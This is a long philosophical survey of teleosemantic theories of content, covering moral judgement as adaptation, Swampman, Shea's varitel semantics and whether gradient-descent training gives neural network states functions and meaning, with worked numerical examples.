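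In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) replied that usefulness and truth can both be part of the same evolutionary explanation. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear of the abdomen that respond to moving air, and the nerve cells connected to them make the insect run the other way. These cells would have been useless if the cockroach had not run, but running helped because the cells fired often enough when a predator was behind it. Explaining why the system evolved therefore requires both the behaviour and the truth of the signal. If moral judgements are evolved representations, explaining why they evolved should also require both, so Street's explanation does not show that truth played no part.

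Artiga claimed only that this argument against moral facts fails, not that there are such facts. He seems to be right, but the comparison with the cockroach shows that a realist would still have to identify moral facts that affected whether condemning something helped, as predators affected whether running helped. Facts about cooperation are the obvious candidates, but a realist who accepts them also has to accept what they imply about cruel practices that aid cooperation.

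All these writers suppose, at least for the sake of argument, that moral judgement is an adaptation. Pölzler (2017), in *Are moral judgements adaptations*, gives three reasons why this is hard to tell. Sinclair notes that his own argument could rely on functions from social learning instead, and this affects who shares a concept with whom.

### A village that approves of whipping

Suppose a village has depended for centuries on dykes that every household must help to repair. When a household fails to turn up, the others whip one of its children. This has kept people working, and everyone approves of it, including adults who were whipped as children. If nobody repaired the dykes, floods would leave each person with 2 sacks of grain a year. With the repairs, each person gets 10. A whipping is as bad for a child as losing 3 sacks. A fine would have worked just as well, but nobody has tried one.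 Later, the government builds a dam, which gives everyone 10 sacks without any repairs. The villagers keep the custom and still approve of it.

If "right" means whatever the community approves of, the villagers are correct both before and after the dam. Kripke's more cautious version of the community view avoids this definition, but it is harder to apply here than in arithmetic, because saying that the whipping remains wrong whatever the villagers think assumes the kind of moral fact in dispute.

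The villagers' approval is true before the dam, given the descriptive content Sinclair assigns to it. He measures mutual benefit against what people would have without cooperation, and even a whipped child has 7 sacks, compared with 2 without it. After the dam, the child still has 7 but would have 10 without cooperation, so the approval is false. The whole village is then wrong about whether the custom benefits everyone, not about whether it is cruel. The possibility of a cheaper and kinder fine doesn't affect whether the approval is true, because several patterns can be mutually beneficial at once.

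The result for slavery is different. If some of the villagers were slaves who did all the repairs and kept 1 sack each, they would be worse off than with the floods. The arrangement would not be mutually beneficial, so approving of it would be an error even if the slaves approved too. Most people want this verdict, but it depends on counting the slaves among those who are supposed to benefit. Perhaps selection favoured moral judgements because they helped members of one's own group at the expense of outsiders. The judgement that slavery is right might then have been true whenever it served the masters.

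A mechanism that evolved to judge customs by how well they support cooperation would give a true signal in favour of whipping until the dam was built. Harms also discusses the revulsion people feel when they see someone mistreat a child, and suggests that it may belong to a separate mechanism, which selection kept because it got children treated properly. A villager who winces at the whipping may therefore have a true signal that it is wrong, even while her approval of it is also true. Harms allows that "wrong" may have several meanings of this kind, and leaves open whether a higher mechanism settles conflicts between them.

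An outsider who condemns the whipping might also wonder whether the villagers' word "right" means the same as hers. It presumably does if content depends on the history of the species. But if content depends on how a word spread within a culture, the two words may have been useful for different reasons. If hers survived because it picked out practices that protect the weak, the villagers could truly call the whipping "right" in their sense and she could truly deny that it was right in hers, without contradicting each other.

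Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this consequence into an objection in the early 1990s. They imagined Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours where people use moral words as we do, but where different natural properties govern that use. They modelled it on Hilary Putnam's story of a planet whose lakes hold XYZ, a liquid that resembles water. Most philosophers say that "water" means something else on Putnam's planet. But it seems natural to say that we disagree with the people of Moral Twin Earth, so Horgan and Timmons concluded that moral words do not get their meaning in the way "water" does. Sean Holland extended the objection to views that tie moral value to people's responses, though *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* argues that the extension depends on his choice of a view that ties the two directly.

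Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, denies that such reactions are evidence about meaning, because they concern an invented language that nobody who has the reaction can speak. A theory of meaning is empirical, and biologists do not test their theories against ordinary opinion about what counts as a biological process. The reactions would be good evidence if everyone competent with a word had to know, at least implicitly, what determines what it applies to. Dowell argues that this asks too much of language learners, and sketches a less demanding account of competence inspired by Millikan. Her argument also weakens Sinclair's case a little, since he relies on what a competent speaker can doubt. But even if she is right, the outsider and the villagers still want incompatible things to happen to the child.

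| View | Approval while the dykes need repair | Approval after the dam |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" means what the community approves of | Correct | Correct |
| Sinclair's descriptive content | Correct | An error |
| Harms, if there is a mechanism for judging customs | Correct, though revulsion may be correct too | An error |
| Error theory, which Joyce thinks remains possible | An error, and so is calling the whipping wrong | The same |
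| Expressivism | An error, in the mouth of anyone who opposes whipping | The same |
| Realism about facts that don't depend on cooperation | An error, if cruelty to children is wrong | The same |
| Content from each culture's own history | Correct, but perhaps a different concept from ours | An error by the village's own standard |

For the expressivist, an outsider who says the villagers are mistaken is opposing whipping and their approval of it. She doesn't need a fact about anyone's history to back this up, but the villagers can call her mistaken on the same basis. The realist's verdict is firmer, but it doesn't come from teleosemantics. If the wrongness of whipping never affected whether approving of it helped anyone, the history of the villagers' approval cannot explain how their word came to be about wrongness.

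### Whether anyone has a reason to listen

Suppose a villager reads all this and concludes that, before the dam, her word "right" applied to whatever kept people cooperating. That would not mean her grandparents had a good reason to whip children, because they, like the hoverfly, could fall short of a standard without failing in a duty.

Harms considered a version of this worry. He granted that someone could know exactly what makes a moral signal true and find that this knowledge lacks the signal's force. He attributed the force to the signal's job, which is to make people comply, and said that a plain description of the same facts has a different job. This explains why the villager *feels* that she must go along with the custom, but not whether she should. Harms was careful to say that he was explaining what norms are, not telling anyone how to live.

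In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot judged human beings, like other living things, by the part their characteristics play in their way of life. Millum (2006) objected that biology offers a better account of function, based on adaptation, and that this account makes Foot's view very implausible because humans are unlikely to be adapted to be as virtuous as possible. On the adaptation account, someone who whipped children for the sake of the dykes might be an excellent specimen of a human being.

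Knowing more about what the words mean would not help either. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything that is right in our sense and in its inhabitants' sense. The visitor still has to decide which sense to be guided by. The villager is in the same position once she understands the outsider's word as well as her own. If she wants the dykes repaired, she has a reason to make people turn up, but a fine could also make them turn up.

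## Does content need a history? Swampman and the accounts that followed, 1987 to 2022

If a moral word gets its content from its function, what the villagers' "right" applied to depended on what such judgements had done for earlier people. The content of the frogs' signals and the pupil's "plus" depended on the past in a similar way. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes home and carries on as Davidson would have, and nobody can tell the difference.

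Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he can't mean house by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson's argument doesn't rely on functions, but teleosemantic theories imply the same conclusion. An item's selected-effect function depends on what earlier items of its kind did, and Swampman's parts have no ancestors. His brain states therefore have no functions and no content, so they are neither true nor false.

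If asked for 68 + 57, Swampman will say 125, as Davidson would have. On these theories, his answer is neither correct nor incorrect, and the same would be true if a fault in his brain made him say 5. Kripke's version of the community view avoids this result, because once Swampman had done a few ordinary sums, his neighbours would be as entitled to say that he means addition as they are to say it of each other.

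Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. *What really lives in the swamp* presents the objection that he is a counterexample to teleosemantics because he has representations but no history of selection. The difficulty is greatest for conscious experience. Many philosophers think that what someone experiences depends only on the physical state of their body at the time. If so, Swampman has a sensation of red whenever Davidson would have had one. It then seems to him that something is red, and such a state can apparently be right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske denied that experience depends only on the body's present state, while Neander and Papineau denied that a conscious creature must have states with content.

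### Water, offspring and a failing heart

Millikan and Neander replied that Swampman has no thoughts and that the intuition that he does is false. They compared content with water. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that was not H2O, but such water was impossible because water is H2O. Similarly, they argued, we can imagine Swampman having beliefs, but he could not have them if belief depends partly on history. Other biological categories also depend on history. For example, a perfect replica of someone's daughter, made by lightning, would not be that person's offspring.

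Neander also tried to explain why the intuition is so strong. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so we are used to inferring a function from apparent design. That habit misleads us about Swampman's eyes, and she believed it also misleads us about his thoughts.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, makes this reply more persuasive with an example. Suppose a blood clot blocks one of Lalor's coronary arteries, and at that moment an exact replica of him appears, clutching its chest. Something is wrong with Lalor, because his heart belongs to a kind that selection kept for pumping blood. But we have no grounds for saying what the replica's "heart" is supposed to do. We could just as well say that the blocked artery is in order and the rest of the organ is at fault.

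The example works less well for thought than for hearts, because Swampman behaves as if he had beliefs. Anyone who assumes that he wants a beer will correctly predict that he will go to the fridge. Millikan held that such predictions succeed only by accident. In her view, what we know about people applies to them as members of a historical kind, *Homo sapiens*, to which Swampman does not belong. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that people also belong to kinds that do not depend on history. If Swampman fell off a cliff, he would fall as a person does, and this would be no accident, since both are physical objects. Millikan needs a further reason to think that content, unlike weight, depends on history.

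### A claim about the actual world

Papineau accepts the intuition that Swampman might have beliefs but regards it as irrelevant, because no such creature exists. He understands teleosemantics as a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, where every creature that has them also has a history of selection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. Some critics argue that there are actual cases relevantly like Swampman, or that for all we know there could be. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argued in 2002 that Papineau's version collapses into analytical functionalism, on which a belief is by definition whatever state plays a certain causal role. Schulte argued in 2020 that Papineau's version gives up the theory's aim of reducing content to something else. Schulte's objection seems the most serious, because if Swampman could have beliefs without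 any history, then having a belief is not the same thing as having the history, even if the two always go together in fact.

Papineau concedes that we could describe people in terms of their present properties alone, and that these descriptions would cover Swampman too. He says only that we would gain nothing by it, since there are no swamp creatures to describe. Shea also objects that if the two kinds of description explain behaviour equally well, the absence of swamp creatures is no reason to prefer the historical one. Papineau would have to show that the historical description explains more.

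### Functions without a past

A third group of philosophers agreed that content depends on functions but denied that functions depend on selection. Bence Nanay holds that, roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. He applies this to the representations that most directly guide action. Such a state represents something if carrying information about it would help the organism. Swampman's visual states would help him avoid falling back into the swamp, so they have content from the start.

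This account allows for malfunction, because an organ may be unable to do something that would be useful. But it seems to count too many cases as malfunction. A frog would benefit if its prey signal also carried the information that no crow was nearby. If that were enough to give the signal this function, a healthy frog's signal would be false whenever a crow was watching, even if there was a fly in front of the frog. Nanay must therefore limit which possibilities count. Shea argues, against forward-looking accounts in general, that almost any effect would promote fitness in some circumstances, and that we need history to say which are relevant. A future benefit also can't explain why an organism behaves as it does now.

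Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2020 that a trait's function is its regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping relatives. On this view, a damaged pineal gland presumably malfunctions because glands of its kind regularly secrete melatonin. But if a disease damaged every pineal gland in the species, none would contribute anything, and we would have to compare them with the glands of earlier generations to say that they were all malfunctioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini's theory permits this comparison, since the relevant population may extend into the past. History then matters, though much less than it does for Millikan. It is unclear which population would set the standard for a creature with no relatives.

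### Shea's conditions for content

Shea keeps history in the theory but requires much less of it. He thinks intuitions about Swampman prove little, so he starts instead from how cognitive scientists use content. They explain successful behaviour by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation. To understand what content is, we should therefore ask what makes an outcome a success. Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious experiences and considers simpler states, such as those that guide a hand towards a cup.

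His answer is a new notion of function. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome in response to a range of different inputs and across a range of relevant external conditions. Shea calls such outcomes robust.
2. Producing it has contributed systematically to the evolutionary success of such systems, to the survival of the individual organism or, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it. Shea says that such outcomes have been stabilised.

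A squirrel raiding a bird feeder shows what robustness is. It gets to the nuts from many starting points, along thin branches and in high winds, and if it falls off, it tries again from the ground. Getting the nuts is also a stabilised outcome in all three ways, since it fed the squirrel's ancestors, has kept this squirrel alive and has rewarded its earlier attempts. The three can also come apart. A rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain acquires a new task function, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival. (Human design can replace the second condition, but Shea doesn't use it to explain where content first comes from, because designers' intentions already have content.)

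The second condition is a narrower version of Wright's proposal that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Critics of Wright described a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it. On Wright's definition, poisoning people seems to be the hose's function. Shea excludes the hose by accepting only the three kinds of history on his list. Millikan had already used evolutionary success, and Dretske learning. Shea adds the survival of an individual organism, which can take very little time.

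For there to be content, the system must also achieve its task functions by means of internal components that bear a usable relation to the world. One such relation is correlation. A component's being in state F carries information about a condition G if F makes G more or less likely than it would otherwise be:

- P(G | F) ≠ P(G).

This is far weaker than Dretske's requirement that the probability be 1. But the change in probability must hold for a single reason throughout the range of cases in which the system uses it. Shea imagines someone who falls ill after eating meat of a certain green, which is a sign of a dangerous bacterium, and then avoids leaves of that colour. By coincidence, the same green in leaves is a sign of a poison. The person is right about the leaves only by luck, because the correlation found in meat does not extend to them. By contrast, someone who has learned from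 small trees that each ring means a year can be right about the age of a tree with 42 rings for the same reason as with the small trees.

Another usable relation is shared structure. Each of a rat's *place cells* fires when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat plans a route, cells for places that are close together tend to be active together, so the links among the cells match the layout of its surroundings. Shea calls his theory *varitel semantics* partly because it allows several kinds of usable relation.

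Any component correlates with many things, so the theory needs a way to choose among them. Shea's rule is that a component represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system achieved its task functions. The firing of certain cells in a frog's eye correlates with both small dark things and food. The correlation with food explains more directly how frogs caught food, because the correlation with small dark things explains it only if we add that small dark things are often food. Unlike Millikan's theory, the rule doesn't require us to find a consumer for each representation. This is an advantage when studying the brain, where most areas both send signals to many others and receive signals from them.

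### A network that sorts objects

One of Shea's examples is ALCOVE, an artificial neural network that the psychologist John Kruschke described in 1992. Shea supposes that someone has trained it to sort objects into box A or box B by category. Its input nodes respond to features such as brightness and size. Each node in the middle layer comes to respond to one particular object, and the output nodes determine the box. Training replaces connections that lead to the wrong box and keeps those that lead to the right one. Putting objects of category A into box A thereby becomes a task function of the network.

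Consider the middle node that responds to object 1, which belongs in box A. Its activity makes each of the following more likely:

- the object has a certain combination of visible features;
- the object is object 1;
- the object belongs to category A;
- the network will put the object into box A.

Suppose, with invented figures, this node is active on 100 occasions. Object 1 is there 90 times, object 3 (also in category A) 6 times, and object 8 (in category B) 4 times, when the light is poor. Each time, the network puts the object into box A. On Shea's account, the node means that object 1 is present, so its state is false on 10 occasions, although only 4 objects end up in the wrong box. The 6 errors with object 3 do no harm, because object 3 belongs in box A too.

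Training kept the network's connections because they put objects of category A into box A, not because they put object 8 there. Putting object 8 into box A in poor light is therefore a failure, however reliably it happens, and we can't reinterpret it as correctly following a different rule that requires it.

It is harder to show that the node represents object 1 rather than category A. Shea suggests a rough test, which is to ask which correlation would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger. If the node were active only for object 1, all 100 objects would go into the right box. But the same would be true if it were active only for objects of category A, so the test gives no answer here. Shea decides the matter by looking at how the network works. It first identifies the object and then sorts it, and if we said that the middle and output nodes both represented the category,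 we would leave out the first step. This is reasonable, but it means that the content depends on which explanation is better. Shea's defence is that what explains what is an objective matter in this case, as in the rest of science. (Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take his theory to leave room for content in language models, though whether their training stabilises anything in the required sense is a separate question.)

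### How soon Swampman could be wrong

Shea argues that without any history there would be nothing for content to explain. He imagines two swamp creatures, Catcher and Misser. When an object flies past, Catcher catches it. Misser reaches slightly too far to one side, and the object glances off the edge of its hand. Each produces its result reliably, from many positions, and adjusts to changes in the object's path. If robustness alone made an outcome a success, Misser would succeed by missing, and an occasional catch would count as a failure. And if a chance change in Catcher's brain made it behave like Misser, it would immediately count as succeeding at something new. We want to say that it has started to go wrong, but nothing in its present dispositions justifies saying so.

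A little history is enough to supply the reason. Shea describes a small robot that an earthquake assembles by chance in an engineer's workshop. It moves back and forth along a bench with a charging point. Suppose the charger is 80 centimetres from one end. The robot has one register for its position and another for a target, and it moves until the difference between them is zero. At first the target changes at random, but when the robot happens to stop at the charger, the power it receives fixes the target at 80. If the robot is later at 30, the difference is 50, and it travels 50 centimetres to the charger.

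Now a fault makes the difference come out 20 too small, so the robot stops at 60 and its battery runs down. On Shea's account, the robot's internal state wrongly represents that it has arrived. If the same fault had occurred before the robot ever reached the charger, stopping at 60 would not have been an error, because nothing would yet have made 80 the right place to stop.

Swampman's simpler states would acquire content in the same piecemeal way. The states that guide his hand might have it after a few successful attempts to pick things up, and Shea notes that an animal can sometimes learn from a single episode. Other states would have no content until Swampman had used them. His apparent memories of Davidson's childhood would never become real ones, but he would soon have real memories of the swamp. Shea's theory doesn't cover conscious thoughts, so it leaves open whether Swampman's have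 content from the first moment and when his "plus" would begin to mean addition.

Neander thought that none of these states would ever come to be about anything. Because learning relies on perceptual abilities that have evolved functions, she thought that Swampman could only "replica-learn". In Lalor's view, by contrast, if a fly is buzzing around Swampman when he appears, and he follows it with his eyes and waves his hand at it, his states are about the fly within moments. If he were moved between planets with different insects before he could complete a single act of perception, his states would be about nothing. Shea's position seems better than either. A child who claps because it makes a parent smile has learned what clapping achieves, and we don't need to know how the child's ancestors lived to see this. But following a fly for a moment does not yet give Swampman anything to fail at.

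### Plants, flies and false distances

On Shea's account, a plant that closes its flowers in response to falling temperature alone represents nothing, because it responds to only one kind of input and so closing them is not a robust outcome. If the plant also responds to fading light, Shea thinks its internal states could well represent that it is evening. By the same conditions, a thermostat with two ways of sensing warmth has representations, but Dretske's magnetic bacteria have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michael Rescorla and others find these conditions too weak, and that Todd Ganson sees no explanatory importance in where Shea draws the line.

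It does seem odd that a second sensor should make so much difference. Shea argues that with one sensor, "it is evening" adds nothing to "the temperature has dropped" as an explanation of what the plant does. With two, the flowers close on both warm and cool evenings, and a list of separate triggers would miss what those closings have in common. He accepts that this explanatory gain is small in a plant and almost nothing in a thermostat, and that it grows as a system becomes more flexible. He also sees no reason why only minds should contain representations. This position is consistent, but it means that a state can have content that isn't worth mentioning.

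Robert Rupert objected that Shea takes too narrow a view of what cognitive scientists use representations to explain, and listed many examples. In a reply to reviewers in 2022, Shea answered that not every output is a candidate for explanation by correct representation. He wrote that deciding which behaviours count as successes is a job for theorists, and that cognitive scientists are not authoritative about it. He seems entitled to say this, since people can rely on a distinction without knowing what underlies it. But this answer also limits the support his theory can draw from scientific practice.

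Shea's account may also produce the over-specific contents that troubled Millikan, because frogs benefited only from flies that were not poisonous. Shea replies that a causal explanation does not list everything that might have gone wrong and didn't. He offers no general theory of causal explanation, and he accepts that some indeterminacy remains. The frog's signal could mean "fly" or "flying nutritious object", so he says it represents something "flyish". A pellet makes the signal false on either reading.

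Shea's theory also rules out some errors that seem possible. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a creature that represents predators 30 feet away as being only 20 feet away, and survives better because this makes it run faster. Shea concludes that if the creature uses this state only for running, and running at that speed is best when a predator is 30 feet away, then the state means "30 feet" and is true. To be wrong about the distance, the creature would need another use for the state, such as throwing stones, that had worked in the past when predators were 20 feet away.

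## Whether training a neural network counts as selection: from 2018

The training procedure for ALCOVE, like that for nearly every neural network in use today, makes each connection slightly stronger or weaker after an error. Shea described it as keeping the connections that put objects in the right box and replacing the others, which makes it sound like breeding, but the procedure doesn't discard connections or try out new ones. Teleosemantic theories base content on a history of selection or learning, so philosophers have had to ask whether these small adjustments can give a network's states functions.

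### One update

A neural network consists of simple units, or nodes, joined by connections that each have a *weight*, a number that determines how strongly one node affects the next. When the network receives an input, such as a photograph coded as numbers, each node produces a number called its *activation*, and the activations of the last nodes are the output. Activations vary with the input, but only training changes the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, propose that a language model's activations are what refer to things and can be true or false. On this view, the vehicles of content are the activations, even though training acts on the weights.

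Training also needs a measure of error, called the *loss*. Take the smallest possible network, which has one weight, w, and predicts a number by multiplying its input, x, by w. Suppose that w is 0.5, x is 2 and the right answer is 3. With the squared error as the loss, one update goes as follows:

1. The prediction is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4.
2. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8.
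3. The gradient is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9.
4. The prediction is now 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the loss is (1.8 − 3)² = 1.44.

This procedure is called *gradient descent*. Further updates on the same example move the weight to 1.14, then to 1.284, and gradually towards 1.5, where the prediction is exactly 3. Large language models have billions of weights, but training adjusts each of them in essentially this way.

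### Directed changes in a single network

Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and in which some variants leave more offspring than others. The example has only one network, and it has no offspring. The procedure also calculated which direction would help before it changed the weight, so 0.9 was not a random variant that happened to do well.

Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless argue that training gives networks functions. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to stay, much as traits that increase fitness do, so the function of an arrangement of weights is its contribution to reducing the loss. They say the crucial difference from natural selection is that training changes the weights in a directed way, but they don't think this matters to teleosemantics. In both cases, they say, a process of optimisation creates a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal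 pursuit of it.

A comparison supports them. Suppose the procedure had instead added or subtracted 0.4 at random and kept the change only if the loss fell. Subtracting would have given a weight of 0.1 and a loss of 7.84, so the procedure would have rejected that change and eventually settled on 0.9. Either way, the weight is 0.9 because that value makes the prediction more accurate, so it would be odd if only the less efficient method gave the weight a function.

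The two methods still differ in that the random procedure tries 0.9 before keeping it, whereas gradient descent adopts 0.9 on the basis of a calculation. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe training as checking whether small changes "would have made the score lower or higher". A selected-effect function depends on what earlier items did, not on what they would have done. However, the next update starts from the prediction that 0.9 actually produces, so a weight that has been through millions of updates does have a history of performance.

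Training a neural network is more like conditioning than like natural selection. A rat that learns to press a bar is a single animal, so the lack of a population of networks need not rule out selection. The rat tries out different behaviours, and food makes one of them more frequent. Training on a fixed set of right answers doesn't involve trying out different behaviours, but many language models go through a second phase of training that does. People or other AI systems rate a variety of responses, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds that got high ratings.

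Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that models with this second phase in particular meet the requirements for having states that are about the world. They don't claim that such models understand anything. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), their view sets two conditions: a state must stand in a suitable causal or informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Whether a model trained on text can meet the first condition is a separate question. Whether training can meet the second depends on how much a process can differ from natural selection and still produce functions.

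### Retention without copying

On the usual selected-effect theory, only things that reproduce or are copied can acquire functions of their own. Garson argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) that this restriction is arbitrary. He defines a trait's function as the activity that caused the trait to be reproduced *or retained* in preference to others in a population.

Garson's main example is the synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell affects another. In experiments in the 1960s, kittens grew up with one eye covered, and most of the neurons in their visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because in kittens that were blind in both eyes from birth, the neurons still responded to both. It seems that the active synapses from the open eye displaced the others. The surviving synapses didn't reproduce, but they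 survived because they carried visual information, so he holds that carrying it is their function.

Critics replied that hard rocks outlast soft ones on a beach, yet nobody thinks the function of a rock's hardness is to withstand the waves. Garson answered that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances, and scattered rocks don't. The critics then proposed rocks that do, such as those that smash into each other in a rockfall or grind together in a rock tumbler. In 2024, Garson revised the definition to exclude these too. The members of a population must now affect one another by using a common resource, as animals do when they crowd round a pool. Rocks in a tumbler wear each other down without using a common resource.

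Gradient descent probably doesn't meet this definition. The values 0.5 and 0.9 never exist side by side, so they can't compete. The connections of a larger network do exist side by side, but gradient descent doesn't usually remove any. One could say that they compete to reduce the same error, since once some have brought the output to its target, the others stop changing, but it is strange to count an error as a resource. The definition better fits pruning, in which engineers delete the connections that contribute least.

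Garson also denies that strengthening alone creates a new function. For example, the link between two neurons may grow stronger without any competition because one often activates the other. But this happens whether or not the result is useful, while gradient descent strengthens a connection only if doing so reduces the loss.

Garson's argument for including synapses was that retention, like reproduction, explains why a thing is there and allows for malfunction. The same argument applies to gradient descent. The weight is 0.9 because of its effect on the prediction, and if a chip fault changed it back to 0.5, the network would be working badly. But this argument may also assign functions to things that have none. A ball that rolls into a hollow follows a gradient too, and it ends up there because the places around it were higher, yet nobody thinks a ball stuck on a ledge is malfunctioning.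 Optimisation alone therefore can't supply a goal, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it does. A better answer is that functions are effects. The weight has its value because it makes the output more accurate, whereas the ball's being low is simply its position, not an effect of that position.

A network's weights might instead have what Millikan calls derived functions. Programmers keep copying the code for gradient descent because earlier copies reduced error, so the code has an ordinary proper function, and the weights it produces could derive their functions from that one. Garson, one of the critics whom Roloff answers, accepts derived functions but thinks that explaining a synapse's function this way is needlessly roundabout. For artificial networks, this explanation has the advantage that the weights don't need to form a population.

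### Which parts get the credit

In an imaginary case from Cappelen and Dever, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She points to a number in the middle of the network, 13,483, and asks what it means. The bank says the number doesn't mean anything by itself and only the whole network assesses her credit. If training gives a function only to the whole network, the bank may be right.

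A slightly larger example suggests that it isn't. Suppose a network has two nodes, A and B, between its input and output. The input is again 2, the target is 3 and the step size is 0.05. At first, A's activation is 2 and B's is 1. A's connection to the output has a weight of 0.5 and B's has a weight of 0, so the output is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1.

| Connection | Old weight | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
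| Input to A | 1 | −4 | 1.2 |
| Input to B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A to output | 0.5 | −8 | 0.9 |
| B to output | 0 | −4 | 0.2 |

The output rises to 2.36, and the loss falls from 4 to about 0.41. The connection from the input to B doesn't change, because B's activation had no effect on the output. It wouldn't have changed even if that activation had been perfectly correlated with something in the world. But the connection from B to the output grows stronger, because B's activation would have been useful there. This closely resembles the recruitment of an indicator in Dretske's account of learning.

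So gradient descent treats the parts of a network differently according to what they contribute, but this doesn't show that each part has its own content. The calculation gives a figure for any mixture of A's and B's activations as easily as for either alone, so we can't use it to determine whether the vehicles are single nodes or patterns across many. An abstract from Umeå University, for a talk on applying teleosemantics to an early method of coding words as lists of numbers, mentions that how to pick out the vehicles in a network is debated.

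The gradient also measures only changes in loss, not what a node responds to. To say what A represents, we would have to find which correlation between A's activation and the world explains why strengthening A's connections reduced the loss over many examples. A might have been useful for different reasons in different examples, and its content might then be indeterminate, like that of the frog's signal.

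### Whose purpose?

Someone may accept all this and still object that people choose the training examples, the loss and when to stop. On this view, a network's states get their content from the designers' purposes, just as written words get their meaning from people. Philosophers call content *derived* if it depends on someone interpreting or intending it, and *original* if it doesn't.

Coelho Mollo and Millière trace the worry about machines to a 1990 article by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad thought the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, were in the same position, and that their symbols had meaning only for the people who read them. The programmers of SHRDLU, a 1968 program that moved virtual blocks in response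 to typed commands, specified by hand what "red" and "block" corresponded to. Nobody does this for the middle nodes of a trained network. The bank had no idea what 13,483 might mean, so any meaning the number has can't come from the bank's intentions.

Borrowed content is more plausible for SmartCredit's output. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases, each with a score from a human assessor, and with other training data the same starting network could have become a judge of people's political affiliations. Suppose the assessors were prejudiced against Lucie's neighbourhood. They would have given her 550, although people with her record repay their loans as reliably as people with a score of 700. The bank wanted a measure of creditworthiness, and by that standard 550 is a mistake. But the loss measured the distance from the assessors' scores, and by that standard 550 is exactly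 right. Most people would probably call it a mistake, which suggests that the designers' purpose matters to what the output means. (Experimenters have since trained networks on objectives that fit two rules, to see which one they learn.)

Even so, a purpose can help give something a function that doesn't continue to depend on that purpose. Garson notes that some selection involves minds, as when animals choose mates or people select artefacts, but that the resulting functions depend on the history and not on anyone's current interests or goals. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for a purpose, yet a sheepdog's perception of a sheep doesn't get its content from the shepherd. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that derived content disappears without an interpreter. But if everyone at the bank forgot what SmartCredit was for, its training history would be unchanged. A teleosemantic theory can't use designers'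 intentions to explain where content first came from, but it can use them to explain a network's content once it has explained the content of those intentions.

Teleosemantics can also be stated without mentioning biology, as the view that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a city but not the reverse. Each carries information about the other, but the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the city. It also implies that optimising words for their effect on an audience does not give them meaning. A liar's words mean what they do only because other speakers use them to tell the truth. For the same reason, training that rewards responses just because people like them might contribute nothing to what those responses mean.

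The obvious objection is that we can't know what a map was optimised to reflect without knowing what the mapmaker was trying to do. We then need an account of the mapmaker's thoughts, and of whatever optimised those, which looks like the regress Papineau described. The usual reply is that some optimisers, such as natural selection, have no minds. Gradient descent has no mind either, and we can calculate that the loss fell from 4 to 1.44 without knowing what the programmer was thinking. But the calculation doesn't determine whether the target, 3, is a number of apples or a temperature. If a person wrote the target down, we may have to ask what that person meant, but if a sensor recorded it, we can avoid the regress by asking what caused the reading.

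### What further learning would correct

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, also wants to explain content without appealing to the programmer, but he appeals to what a system would learn next rather than to its past. He sets aside networks that learn from labelled examples, because whoever labels the examples supplies what a theory of content should explain. His model is a system that predicts its own next input and corrects itself when the prediction fails.

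Suppose such a system takes a plastic decoy for a duck. From what it has already learned, it predicts quacking and feathers. The decoy doesn't quack, so the learning mechanism revises the system's internal state to depend more on quacking and less on, say, floating. Both decoys and ducks set off the state now, but further learning would tie it more closely to ducks. Buckner concludes that the state is already about ducks. He defines a state's content as whatever property "properly functioning" error-correction learning would probably make the state better at indicating in the system's environment, if the state is revised at all.

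Buckner's theory allows a state to be wrong while the system is still learning, so unlike Dretske's first theory, it doesn't need a moment at which learning stops. To detect a mistake, the system only has to compare what it predicted with what it now receives, as when it predicted a quack and there was none. It doesn't need information about where its learning will lead, a requirement that would make the theory circular.

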